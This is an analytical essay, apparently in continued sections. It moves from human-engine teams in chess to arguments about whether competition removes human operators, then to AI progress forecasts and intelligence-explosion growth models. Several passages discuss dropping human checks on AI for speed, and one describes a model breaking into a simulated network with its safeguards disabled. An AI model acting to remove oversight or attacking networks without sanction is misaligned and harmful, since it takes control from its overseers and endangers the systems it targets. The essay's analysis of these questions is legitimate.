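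Chess is a good test of the middle three premises because people have played it without computers, with them and against them for decades, and ratings put the results on one scale. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The expected average is 0.64 for a lead of 100 rating points and 0.91 for a lead of 400.

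### The amateurs who won in 2005

In May and June 2005 the chess server Playchess held a *freestyle* tournament, in which entrants could get help from any computers, books or people. Several grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, entered with *engines*, programs that analyse positions and choose moves. The favourite was Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine in Abu Dhabi. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the tournament.

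ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the ratings of the two members of the winning team, ZackS, as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters. Without computers, a player that far behind should score about a third of a point in a hundred games. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½ to 1½, although he had help from engines and a colleague rated above 2600.

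Neither of the two Hydra machines reached the quarter-finals. One had 16 processors, played with no human involvement and finished 24th of 43, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The other had 32 processors and a person who intervened, and finished 16th, although its makers had installed that version only two days earlier and had not fully tested it. Both finished well behind two weak players who used three computers. Yet later that month Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, by 5½ to ½ when he played without a computer.

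Those three were ordinary desktop machines. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen explain how they chose their moves. They usually picked no more than three candidates, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines, and when one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. Sometimes they overruled both. In the game that decided the final, nearly every engine recommended a small pawn move on move 23, but they moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his queen before he could advance his pawns.

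Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had proposed this kind of chess, wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", a lesson people still quote. He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

"Weak" here means weak at chess. Stephen told the organisers that his main qualification was that he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, so he was probably among the most experienced operators in the tournament. He and Cramton also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions. The result is good evidence that the strongest machine didn't decide the tournament, but it doesn't show that an unskilled person could have won.

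Luck is unlikely to explain the pair's result. A single win decided the final, but they had also finished a full point ahead of the field in both earlier stages. By July 2007 they had fallen to 33rd on the rating list for freestyle players, probably because others had learned to work in similar ways.

An earlier experiment suggests why grandmasters' chess skill counted for so little. In 1998 Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played again, each with a computer, and drew 3–3. Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

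### What people still added in 2007 and 2014

Two years after the amateurs' win, an engine playing by itself came first of 112 entrants in the main stage of a freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The engine was Rybka, running on a 32-processor machine called Mission Control. It came sixth in the ten-player final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won the tournament with the help of his wife Iweta, an expert on one of their main openings. The player in fourth place had let an engine play alone in all but two games.

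In the first round of the final, Mission Control's opponents exploited a weakness of engines at the time. They followed a fashionable opening until move 21, when a fairly new move took the machine beyond its *opening book*, the stored moves it could play without calculating. The machine kept playing quickly when it needed to calculate for a long time. Three moves later, the opponents began an attack that relied on a sacrifice too far ahead for the machine to find. They had found it with their own engine, after a short analysis in which they chose the lines for the engine to examine.

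A statistical comparison found a smaller advantage for people. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers alone. Freestyle players made up 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of mistakes. Human help seems to have made the best move more likely without making mistakes smaller on average.

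The best direct measurement comes from a 2014 tournament with 30 players, most of them *centaurs*, or teams of a person and an engine. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament's director, reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines playing alone by 53½ to 42½. That is a score of 55.7%, equivalent to a lead of 40 rating points. Centaurs had played White, who moves first, more often than Black, and weighting the two colours equally reduces the lead to about 30 points.

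Even that lead is uncertain. Centaurs won 24 of the 37 games that were not drawn, and two equally strong sides would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Centaurs also had no advantage over the best-equipped opponent, a private engine running on 16 and 20 processor cores. They won four of their 30 games against it, lost four and drew 22.

Nickel writes that people could still decide how long to think, choose which lines to analyze more deeply, compare engines that disagreed, and pick between moves the engines rated equally. Some of this took time that an engine playing alone did not lose. People could also trust the engines too much. In one game, several engines rated a winning queen check as no better than a draw, and the player with Black accepted that rating. His opponent saw the strength of the check while Black was still thinking.

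Centaurs and engines in that tournament had tools of similar quality. A 2014 match tested whether a very strong player could make up for a weaker tool. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (2014) reports that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost 3–1 to Stockfish over four games. In two of them he had help from Rybka, which had been the best engine a few years earlier, and he scored half a point. In the other two he had an extra pawn instead. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky describes his own attempt, in which he scored half a point less than Nakamura over four games. These samples are very small, but neither grandmaster could win a game with an engine only slightly out of date, whereas in 2005 two amateurs on home computers had finished far above a supercomputer.

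### When nearly every game is a draw

*Correspondence chess*, in which players have days to consider each move, gives people the most time to contribute. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and the winning margin in its world championship has collapsed:

| Final | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| **5th, 1965–1968** | 12 |
| **29th, 2015–2018** | 3 |
| **32nd, 2020–2022** | 2 |
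| **33rd, 2022–2025** | Ten players shared the title |

A few years earlier, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, could still beat engines by working harder than his opponents. In a 2017 game he played a bishop move that engines rated as bad because it seemed to lose a piece. He said in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that a computer will keep rating the move as bad for days, but that it rated the idea as good once he played out the next few moves and restarted the analysis. He guessed that engines stop examining lines that look lost early on, so a person had to make them search further.

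That opportunity has nearly disappeared. Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that everything changed with engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions. One of his wins in the championship came from a clerical error. In another game, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to provoke a single pawn advance. Continuing the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is a draw under the rules.

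In the next final, human accidents decided the standings. Uski's (2023) forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, records 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. The first nine wins appeared in December, after the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov died with games unfinished. Freestyle chess had already reached a similar point, with a participant in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* putting the draw rate at 89% and noting that most blunders were mouse slips.

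Ratings have also lost much of their predictive value. In one 2025 preliminary group, six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew every game with one another, according to the ICCF. Under the rating formula, the highest-rated of them should score 94% against the lowest. A similar group had one decisive game among its top six. Each group also had a much lower-rated seventh player who lost every game, but the tables don't show whether these players were outplayed or stopped moving.

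People add little, if anything, to chess engines, partly because the engines play so much better than they do and partly because good play on both sides leads to a draw, which leaves little room for improvement. Because of these draws, a stronger engine usually can't beat a good enough opponent either. In the final of a leading engine championship in February 2019, 81% of the games were drawn, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 14 superfinal statistics* (2019).

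Opening preparation no longer seems to make much difference in correspondence chess, because if it did, the best-prepared players should win more often than they do. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that players contribute as well as engines, because the two research the opening together. The article is right that players prepare before a game starts, but it was promoting a database of correspondence games and predates most of the change that Edwards describes.

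### Why chess may mislead

When chess is played without restrictions, a player with an engine has a decisive advantage over people without one, and needs no skill. A beginner who copied a current engine's moves would beat the world champion. Online chess sites therefore ban engines in most games and spend heavily on catching players who use them.

Chess makes this easier than most fields would. The rules are fixed, so an engine never meets a situation its designers did not allow for. Every game ends in a clear result, so developers can test an engine over huge numbers of games, and the engine can learn by playing itself. In business or war, feedback can take years, and people may disagree about what counts as winning. An operator there can contribute by noticing that the objective is wrong, which no chess player needs to do.

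The third feature is that the tool is cheap to copy, which makes chess misleading in the opposite direction. Anybody can download Stockfish for free, so no correspondence player can keep a better engine from the others for long. The draws in those tournaments show what happens when everyone has nearly the same excellent tool, but they provide no evidence about a world in which only one party has it.

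Writers have nevertheless drawn broad lessons from freestyle chess. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeated the formula about weak humans and better processes as advice to businesses, and War on the Rocks' *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022) applied the 2005 result, by then more than 15 years old, to military AI. In a book quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov himself had written that the chess contest between people and machines ended in "game over" after a few years of struggle.

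The independent researcher Gwern Branwen called such optimism irresponsible. In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, Branwen estimated that centaurs had been better than engines for barely a decade in chess and for a year at most in Go. A reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Branwen replied that the people who had celebrated centaurs should then not have generalised from chess either. That is a fair answer to Kasparov, but it does not refute the reader's objection, because if chess is a poor guide, it supports neither lasting partnership nor rapid replacement.

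### Whether competition removes the operator

Branwen had made a more general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A *tool AI* only gives information or advice, and a person decides what to do with it, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. Some researchers had proposed building only tools, for safety. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete them because agents don't have to wait for a person, and because choosing actions also helps a system learn, for example when it chooses which data to study or which experiment to run next.

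The argument about waiting is an application of Amdahl's law. Suppose an AI takes one minute to propose a step and a person takes four minutes to check it. Making the AI ten times as fast shortens each step from 5 minutes to 4.1. A rival that uses the same faster AI but skips the check takes 0.1 minutes per step, which is 41 times as fast.

Dropping the human check is worthwhile only if the mistakes the person would have caught do less harm than the delay. This soon became true in chess, because engines stopped making mistakes that people could find. In surgery or banking, the harm from one serious mistake may outweigh months of saved time, and a regulator or insurer may insist on the check whether or not it is worth the delay. Branwen's argument is strongest where actions are fast, mistakes do little harm and nobody outside the contest can impose rules on it.

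In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the world. They think people have always gained power through technology and organisation rather than intelligence alone, so AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, and more and more of people's work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

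Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception. They argued that few real-world tasks leave machines so much room to surpass people, because in areas such as forecasting political events much of the error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Mathematics and programming have since turned out to have plenty of room above the level of most human experts, which counts against part of this view. But the distinction between capability and power does not depend on that prediction. Chess engines have been unbeatable for years but hold no titles, because the institutions that run chess don't let them compete. The organisers of Lenat's war game likewise asked him and Eurisko to stay away after two wins.

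Such rules work only where someone can enforce them. A chess federation can disqualify a player, but no comparable authority can disqualify a state or a criminal group. The disagreement with Branwen is therefore largely about where the decisive contests take place. Within markets and legal systems, people can keep a role by requiring one. But between rivals that no authority can control, whoever keeps a slow human in charge may lose to someone who does not.

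### Two findings from computer security

Computer security is a contest of the second kind, since attackers ignore the rules. Two British government bodies published findings in late 2026 that seem to conflict. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI were rising sharply, but that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. In December, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished.

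The institute's result is strong evidence that the best models need no skilled operator for this kind of task, but weaker evidence that they beat skilled people, because nobody was defending the network. The institute had made the task difficult, but it had also switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than intended.

The centre described real organisations, but the attackers it observed mostly used weaker tools. They ran automated software with cheap, openly available models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre's finding suggests that careful defenders can hold off such attackers, whose methods were faster and cheaper than before but not new. It can't show that the same precautions would stop the strongest model, and the institute's network had already been hardened against attack.

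Both findings can therefore be true, but neither tested the dominance argument's premise about rivals, which concerns a contest between the strongest system and skilled people actively defending themselves with slightly weaker ones. Freestyle chess was that kind of contest for about a decade, and the answer to whether the stronger tool decides the result changed during that time. The institute could run a similar contest in computer security by repeating its test with a team defending the network, giving the defenders last year's model in some runs and the attacker's model in others.

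## Extrapolating a trend that people helped to produce

The dominance argument depends on one developer getting well ahead of its rivals. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could get that far ahead by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought it could, and called this "foom". In a passage reprinted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to leave one AI far smarter than anything else. Hanson expected progress to keep coming from many small contributions. Both cited Eurisko, Lenat's war-game program, as evidence.

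### What Eurisko was evidence of

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. One of his examples was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Suppose it runs on its own code and becomes 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find a further improvement a fifth as large, then another a fifth of that. The gains of 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on never total more than 25%. If each round yields k times the gain of the round before, the total approaches the first gain divided by (1 − k) when k is below 1, and grows without limit when k is 1 or more.

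Eurisko seemed a better candidate than a compiler because it could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for rewriting rules. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Yet it stopped improving, even with Lenat pruning its rules, and Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Ordinary tools such as the computer mouse make their designers a little more productive, but people still do most of the work of designing the next tool, so k stays below 1. In a follow-up post of 1 December 2008, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a capable process turned on itself should either stall or explode, and that progress at a human pace was very unlikely.

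Hanson preferred Lenat's own lesson from Eurisko, that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat went on to lead Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If knowledge is what AI lacks, a program gains less by redesigning itself, and a sudden takeoff becomes less plausible.

Hanson had made a similar argument ten years earlier, in a message quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity* (1998). He said that becoming a good AI programmer took years of reading and experience. If most progress came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good as anyone else. Yudkowsky responded with new genetics research that challenged the idea that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later version of Hanson's view, that intelligence consists of many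 fairly specific tools, much as industry does.

Later developments support parts of both positions. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc's tidy entries to arrive well before any that could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from the open web. The amount of knowledge they took in still mattered a great deal, and people had written most of it. Gundlach's team, however, traced most of the efficiency gain they reconstructed to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which looks like progress by big insights.

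Hanson's one-page test can't settle whether gains come from algorithms or skill, because it treats inventing a method and implementing it as one skill. A good summary of the transformer fits on a page, but understanding it isn't enough to keep a training run stable across thousands of processors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update*, when large models had produced impressive demonstrations but little commercial use. He observed that the models did "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement, and that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. The first observation is out of date, since AI now speeds up building its successors. METR, quoted by The Indian Express, reported signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

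A reader commenting on Hanson's post proposed the term "human-assisted" foom. The reader asked whether any speedup in AI progress comes from more people joining the field, experts improving faster, or design ideas becoming easier to test. The answer affects forecasts because the supply of new recruits will eventually run out and people can improve only so fast, but better tools might keep coming.

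### When a trend line can be extended

AI capability has risen steadily while compute, spending, data and the effort of skilled researchers have all increased. Extrapolating this trend is sound if these inputs keep growing at the rates that produced it, or if something else makes up for any that slow down. Keeping the same number of researchers may not be enough, because steady progress may have required a growing number. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, models growth in both compute and human labour as slowing over time.

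The trend that forecasters extend most often is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR also publishes a stricter version with an 80% success rate, which gives shorter times. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a rise in the 50% horizon for software and research tasks from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, a doubling at least every four and a half months. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended this trend to estimate when AI would surpass human programmers.

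Nobody helps the model during these tests, so the score doesn't reflect an operator's skill at correcting it. People do choose and write the tasks, usually so that a program can mark the answers, and each task's length is measured by how long other people take to do it. METR's times are meant to represent a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Using specialists' times would lower every point on the graph without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a tenfold reduction would delay any target by about 13 months.

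The people who build AI models account for much of the trend's slope. Each new record comes from a new model, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. They came from new ways of training models to reason, which researchers had to invent and make work. Extending the trend therefore assumes that people or AIs will keep inventing such methods at the same rate.

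### A forecast built on uplift

Another weakness of the time horizon as a forecasting tool is that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to do all of a company's coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

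Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method that extends coding uplift instead. They wanted to predict the arrival of the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of their model assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

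u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t / T)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now, and T is the doubling time in months. Solving for the time needed to reach a target U gives:

t = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Other inputs give very different waits:

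| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.04x** | 31 months | 44 months | 89 months |
| **1.2x** | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| **2x** | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| **4x** | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The first two starting values come from METR's second trial, and 4x is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April. Starting from 1.2x with Kokotajlo's doubling time puts the Automated Coder in May 2029. Starting from 4x with a doubling time of 3.5 months puts it in May 2027, or around the end of January if the count starts from the April survey. The target matters much less, since using the full model's median target of 32x adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's 21.

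People who disagree about how to divide the credit between AI and its users will put different numbers into this formula, because the starting value depends on how much of an engineer's present output is due to the tool. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, for the reasons METR itself gave. He settled on 2x partly because of the Anthropic survey and partly because Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated a 1.7x uplift for AI research labour as a whole.

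The doubling time also depends on how credit is divided between models and engineers, because measured uplift rises both when models improve and when engineers learn to use them better. If learning accounts for half of the recent doublings and stops once everyone is proficient, the doubling time would then rise from 5 months to 10, and the wait from 21 months to 42.

The 3.5-month doubling time is based on two surveys of Anthropic's staff. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in the first survey and 4x in the second, seven months later, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the newest model at the time of the second survey, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. They accepted that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that the doubling time would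 still hold unless the bias was growing.

That defence works if staff exaggerate the added part, uplift minus 1, by a constant factor. It fails for some other errors because the first survey's figure is so close to 1. If the true uplift was 1.1x at the first survey and the later figure was right, the added part grew thirtyfold, faster than the surveys implied. If Anthropic's staff were as mistaken as the developers in METR's first trial, who also believed their uplift was 1.25x, the added part was negative at the start, so its growth to a positive number has no doubling time.

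By definition, a company at the Automated Coder threshold would be indifferent between having only AI coders and having only human ones, so each group alone would produce about the same amount. But an uplift of 20x means the two together produce 20 times as much as people alone. Losing either group would reduce output by 95%, and the Shapley value would give each half the credit. On this reading, an Automated Coder could replace what engineers used to produce without AI, but engineers could still be adding a great deal to what AI produces.

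The project also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their final median dates for the arrival of the Automated Coder were also further apart than the dates from the three methods: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

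### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led the group to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on compute as well as labour.

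The update uses a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his co-authors had expected it later. In November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

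| What the method extends | Arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each point on a capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

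The method based on research taste depends least on whether algorithms or people get credit for the gains. It assumes that the recent pace will last, whatever caused it, so it could still work if a new training method turned out to be responsible, provided that builders or AI keep finding more methods. Some direct evidence about taste comes from preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August. In those tests, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

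The February 2027 date depends almost entirely on how much of the faster pace is credited to AI. It comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7x. If AI caused half of the doubling in pace, instead of METR's tentative 80%, its effect would be only about 1.5x. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it AI caused.

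Anthropic's redactions to METR's report leave outsiders little evidence to settle the number. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the findings, also called for far more and better evidence.

The group's dates had moved before because of assumptions about how much AI contributes to progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. Early in 2026 the group shortened its assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, one of several changes that brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November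 update reversed the 2025 change by attributing far more of the current pace of progress to AI.

Reaching automation sooner does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats that as a separate question about how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next, which is similar to what Yudkowsky's k measured.

### How well earlier forecasts have done

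Forecasters who expected past trends to continue have mostly done better than those who expected a slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Expecting what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

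| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test** | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **METR's 80% time horizon** | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| **Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

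Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests. One of his mistakes was to forecast a pace about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend after it. The faster trend continued. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, which many had considered extreme, came closer than most forecasts. By the group's own count, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario described.

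The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind around 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. Whether the Riemann proof counts as AI solving a problem depends on how much credit Alpöge deserves, but that dispute matters little when the median forecast was off by about 28 years.

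Not every forecast was too low. Todd predicted combined revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks this may be too high. He and most others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

By contrast, Naam's data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons than benchmark scores would predict. Models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

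Specialists' speed explains part of the gap. If they really are ten times as fast as the people who set METR's scale, the remaining gaps are only about fourfold and threefold. That is roughly two doublings, or eight months of growth at four months per doubling. Naam's comparison may also reveal some of the human work behind benchmark scores. Whoever writes a test task has to specify it completely and decide what counts as success. A researcher in the middle of a project often hasn't done that, so the model has to guess.

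A slower rate of growth would damage the forecasts more than a low starting point would. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Google published figures for only one period, so the claim about growth is based on a few months of data from one company. Researchers may also have given the models messier jobs as they came to trust them, which would have made success rates rise more slowly than the models' ability.

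Todd and Naam can both be right, because most of Todd's forecasts were about tests with clear answers and Naam's data are about research as people do it. Revenue is a partial exception, since customers pay for help with real work, but it also depends on how well they have learned to use the product. Naam's data are more relevant to predicting when AI will replace its builders, while Todd's cover a longer period and many more trends. Developers kept spending more during those 18 months and their researchers kept finding new methods, so the record includes no trend that continued after the people behind it stopped contributing.

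## Growth models of automated AI research

Even if AI took over all the work of AI researchers, a software intelligence explosion would not be certain. Better software would supply more and better automated researchers, but improvements would get harder to find and the researchers would have to share the same processors for their experiments. Economists have adapted models of ordinary technological growth to work out whether the added research would outweigh these limits. To use one, a forecaster has to decide how much of past progress came from researchers' work and how much from the growing amount of compute they could experiment with.

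### The research production function

Let A be the quality of AI software, which rises when the same hardware can do more. In the standard model it improves as follows:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

E is research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Research input combines labour, L, with the compute available for experiments, K:

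E = L^a × K^(1 − a)

Labour's share, a, lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.6, 10% more labour raises research input by about 6%, and 10% more compute raises it by about 4%.

The *returns to research*, r, are λ divided by β. When research input doubles, software improves faster until the easier improvements run out, and r is the number of times software doubles before progress slows to its old speed.

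Suppose AI now does all the labour. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(aλ − β). This rate rises as software improves only if aλ is greater than β, that is, if a × r is greater than 1. If a × r is below 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last.

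Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they require only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress would become infinite after eight months if this pattern continued. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

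### How large labour's share has to be

In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt estimated how fast three things were growing each year in work on language models: software efficiency by 3x to 4x, labour by 1.6x and hardware by 4x. His labour figure allows for changes in the quality of researchers and for the effort they waste by working in parallel. If growth has been steady, r is the logarithm of software growth divided by the logarithm of growth in research input. Taking 3.5x for software gives these results:

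| Labour's share, a | Yearly growth in research input | r | a × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.6x | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| **0.7** | 2.1x | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| **0.6** | 2.3x | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| **0.5** | 2.5x | 1.35 | 0.67 |

The growth models lead to an explosion if researchers account for more than about 0.64 of past progress, and to a fizzle if they account for less. Two people who accept the same growth rates should therefore expect opposite outcomes if one credits past progress entirely to researchers and the other credits half of it to compute.

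Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times slower, which implies a share of about 0.6, just below the threshold. If they worked only 2 times slower, the share would be 0.70 and progress would accelerate. At 3 times slower, the share would be 0.52 and a × r would be 0.72.

This calculation is an illustration, and its inputs have changed. The method used here corrects an error in Greenblatt's first version, and he accepted the correction. He also came to think that doubling training efficiency might quadruple the useful labour from AI, because the gain can go into more capable models instead of more copies. That would double a × r to about 1.8. Epoch AI's more recent best guesses, 10x a year for software and 5x for training compute, give about 1.5 at a share of 0.6, but its range for software, 2x to 50x, gives values from 0.45 to 2.5. By 2026 AI was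 also doing some of the research labour, so 1.6x is probably too low for labour and the newer results are probably too high.

### The case for an explosion

In March 2025 Forethought argued that an explosion was fairly likely. Its main evidence was an Epoch AI estimate that r was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for post-training and for new abilities that efficiency measures miss, Forethought put r at 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to include the penalty for fixed compute, so this second range corresponds to a × r in the table.

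A fizzle could still be fast. If software were doubling every month when AI took over and the adjusted returns were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

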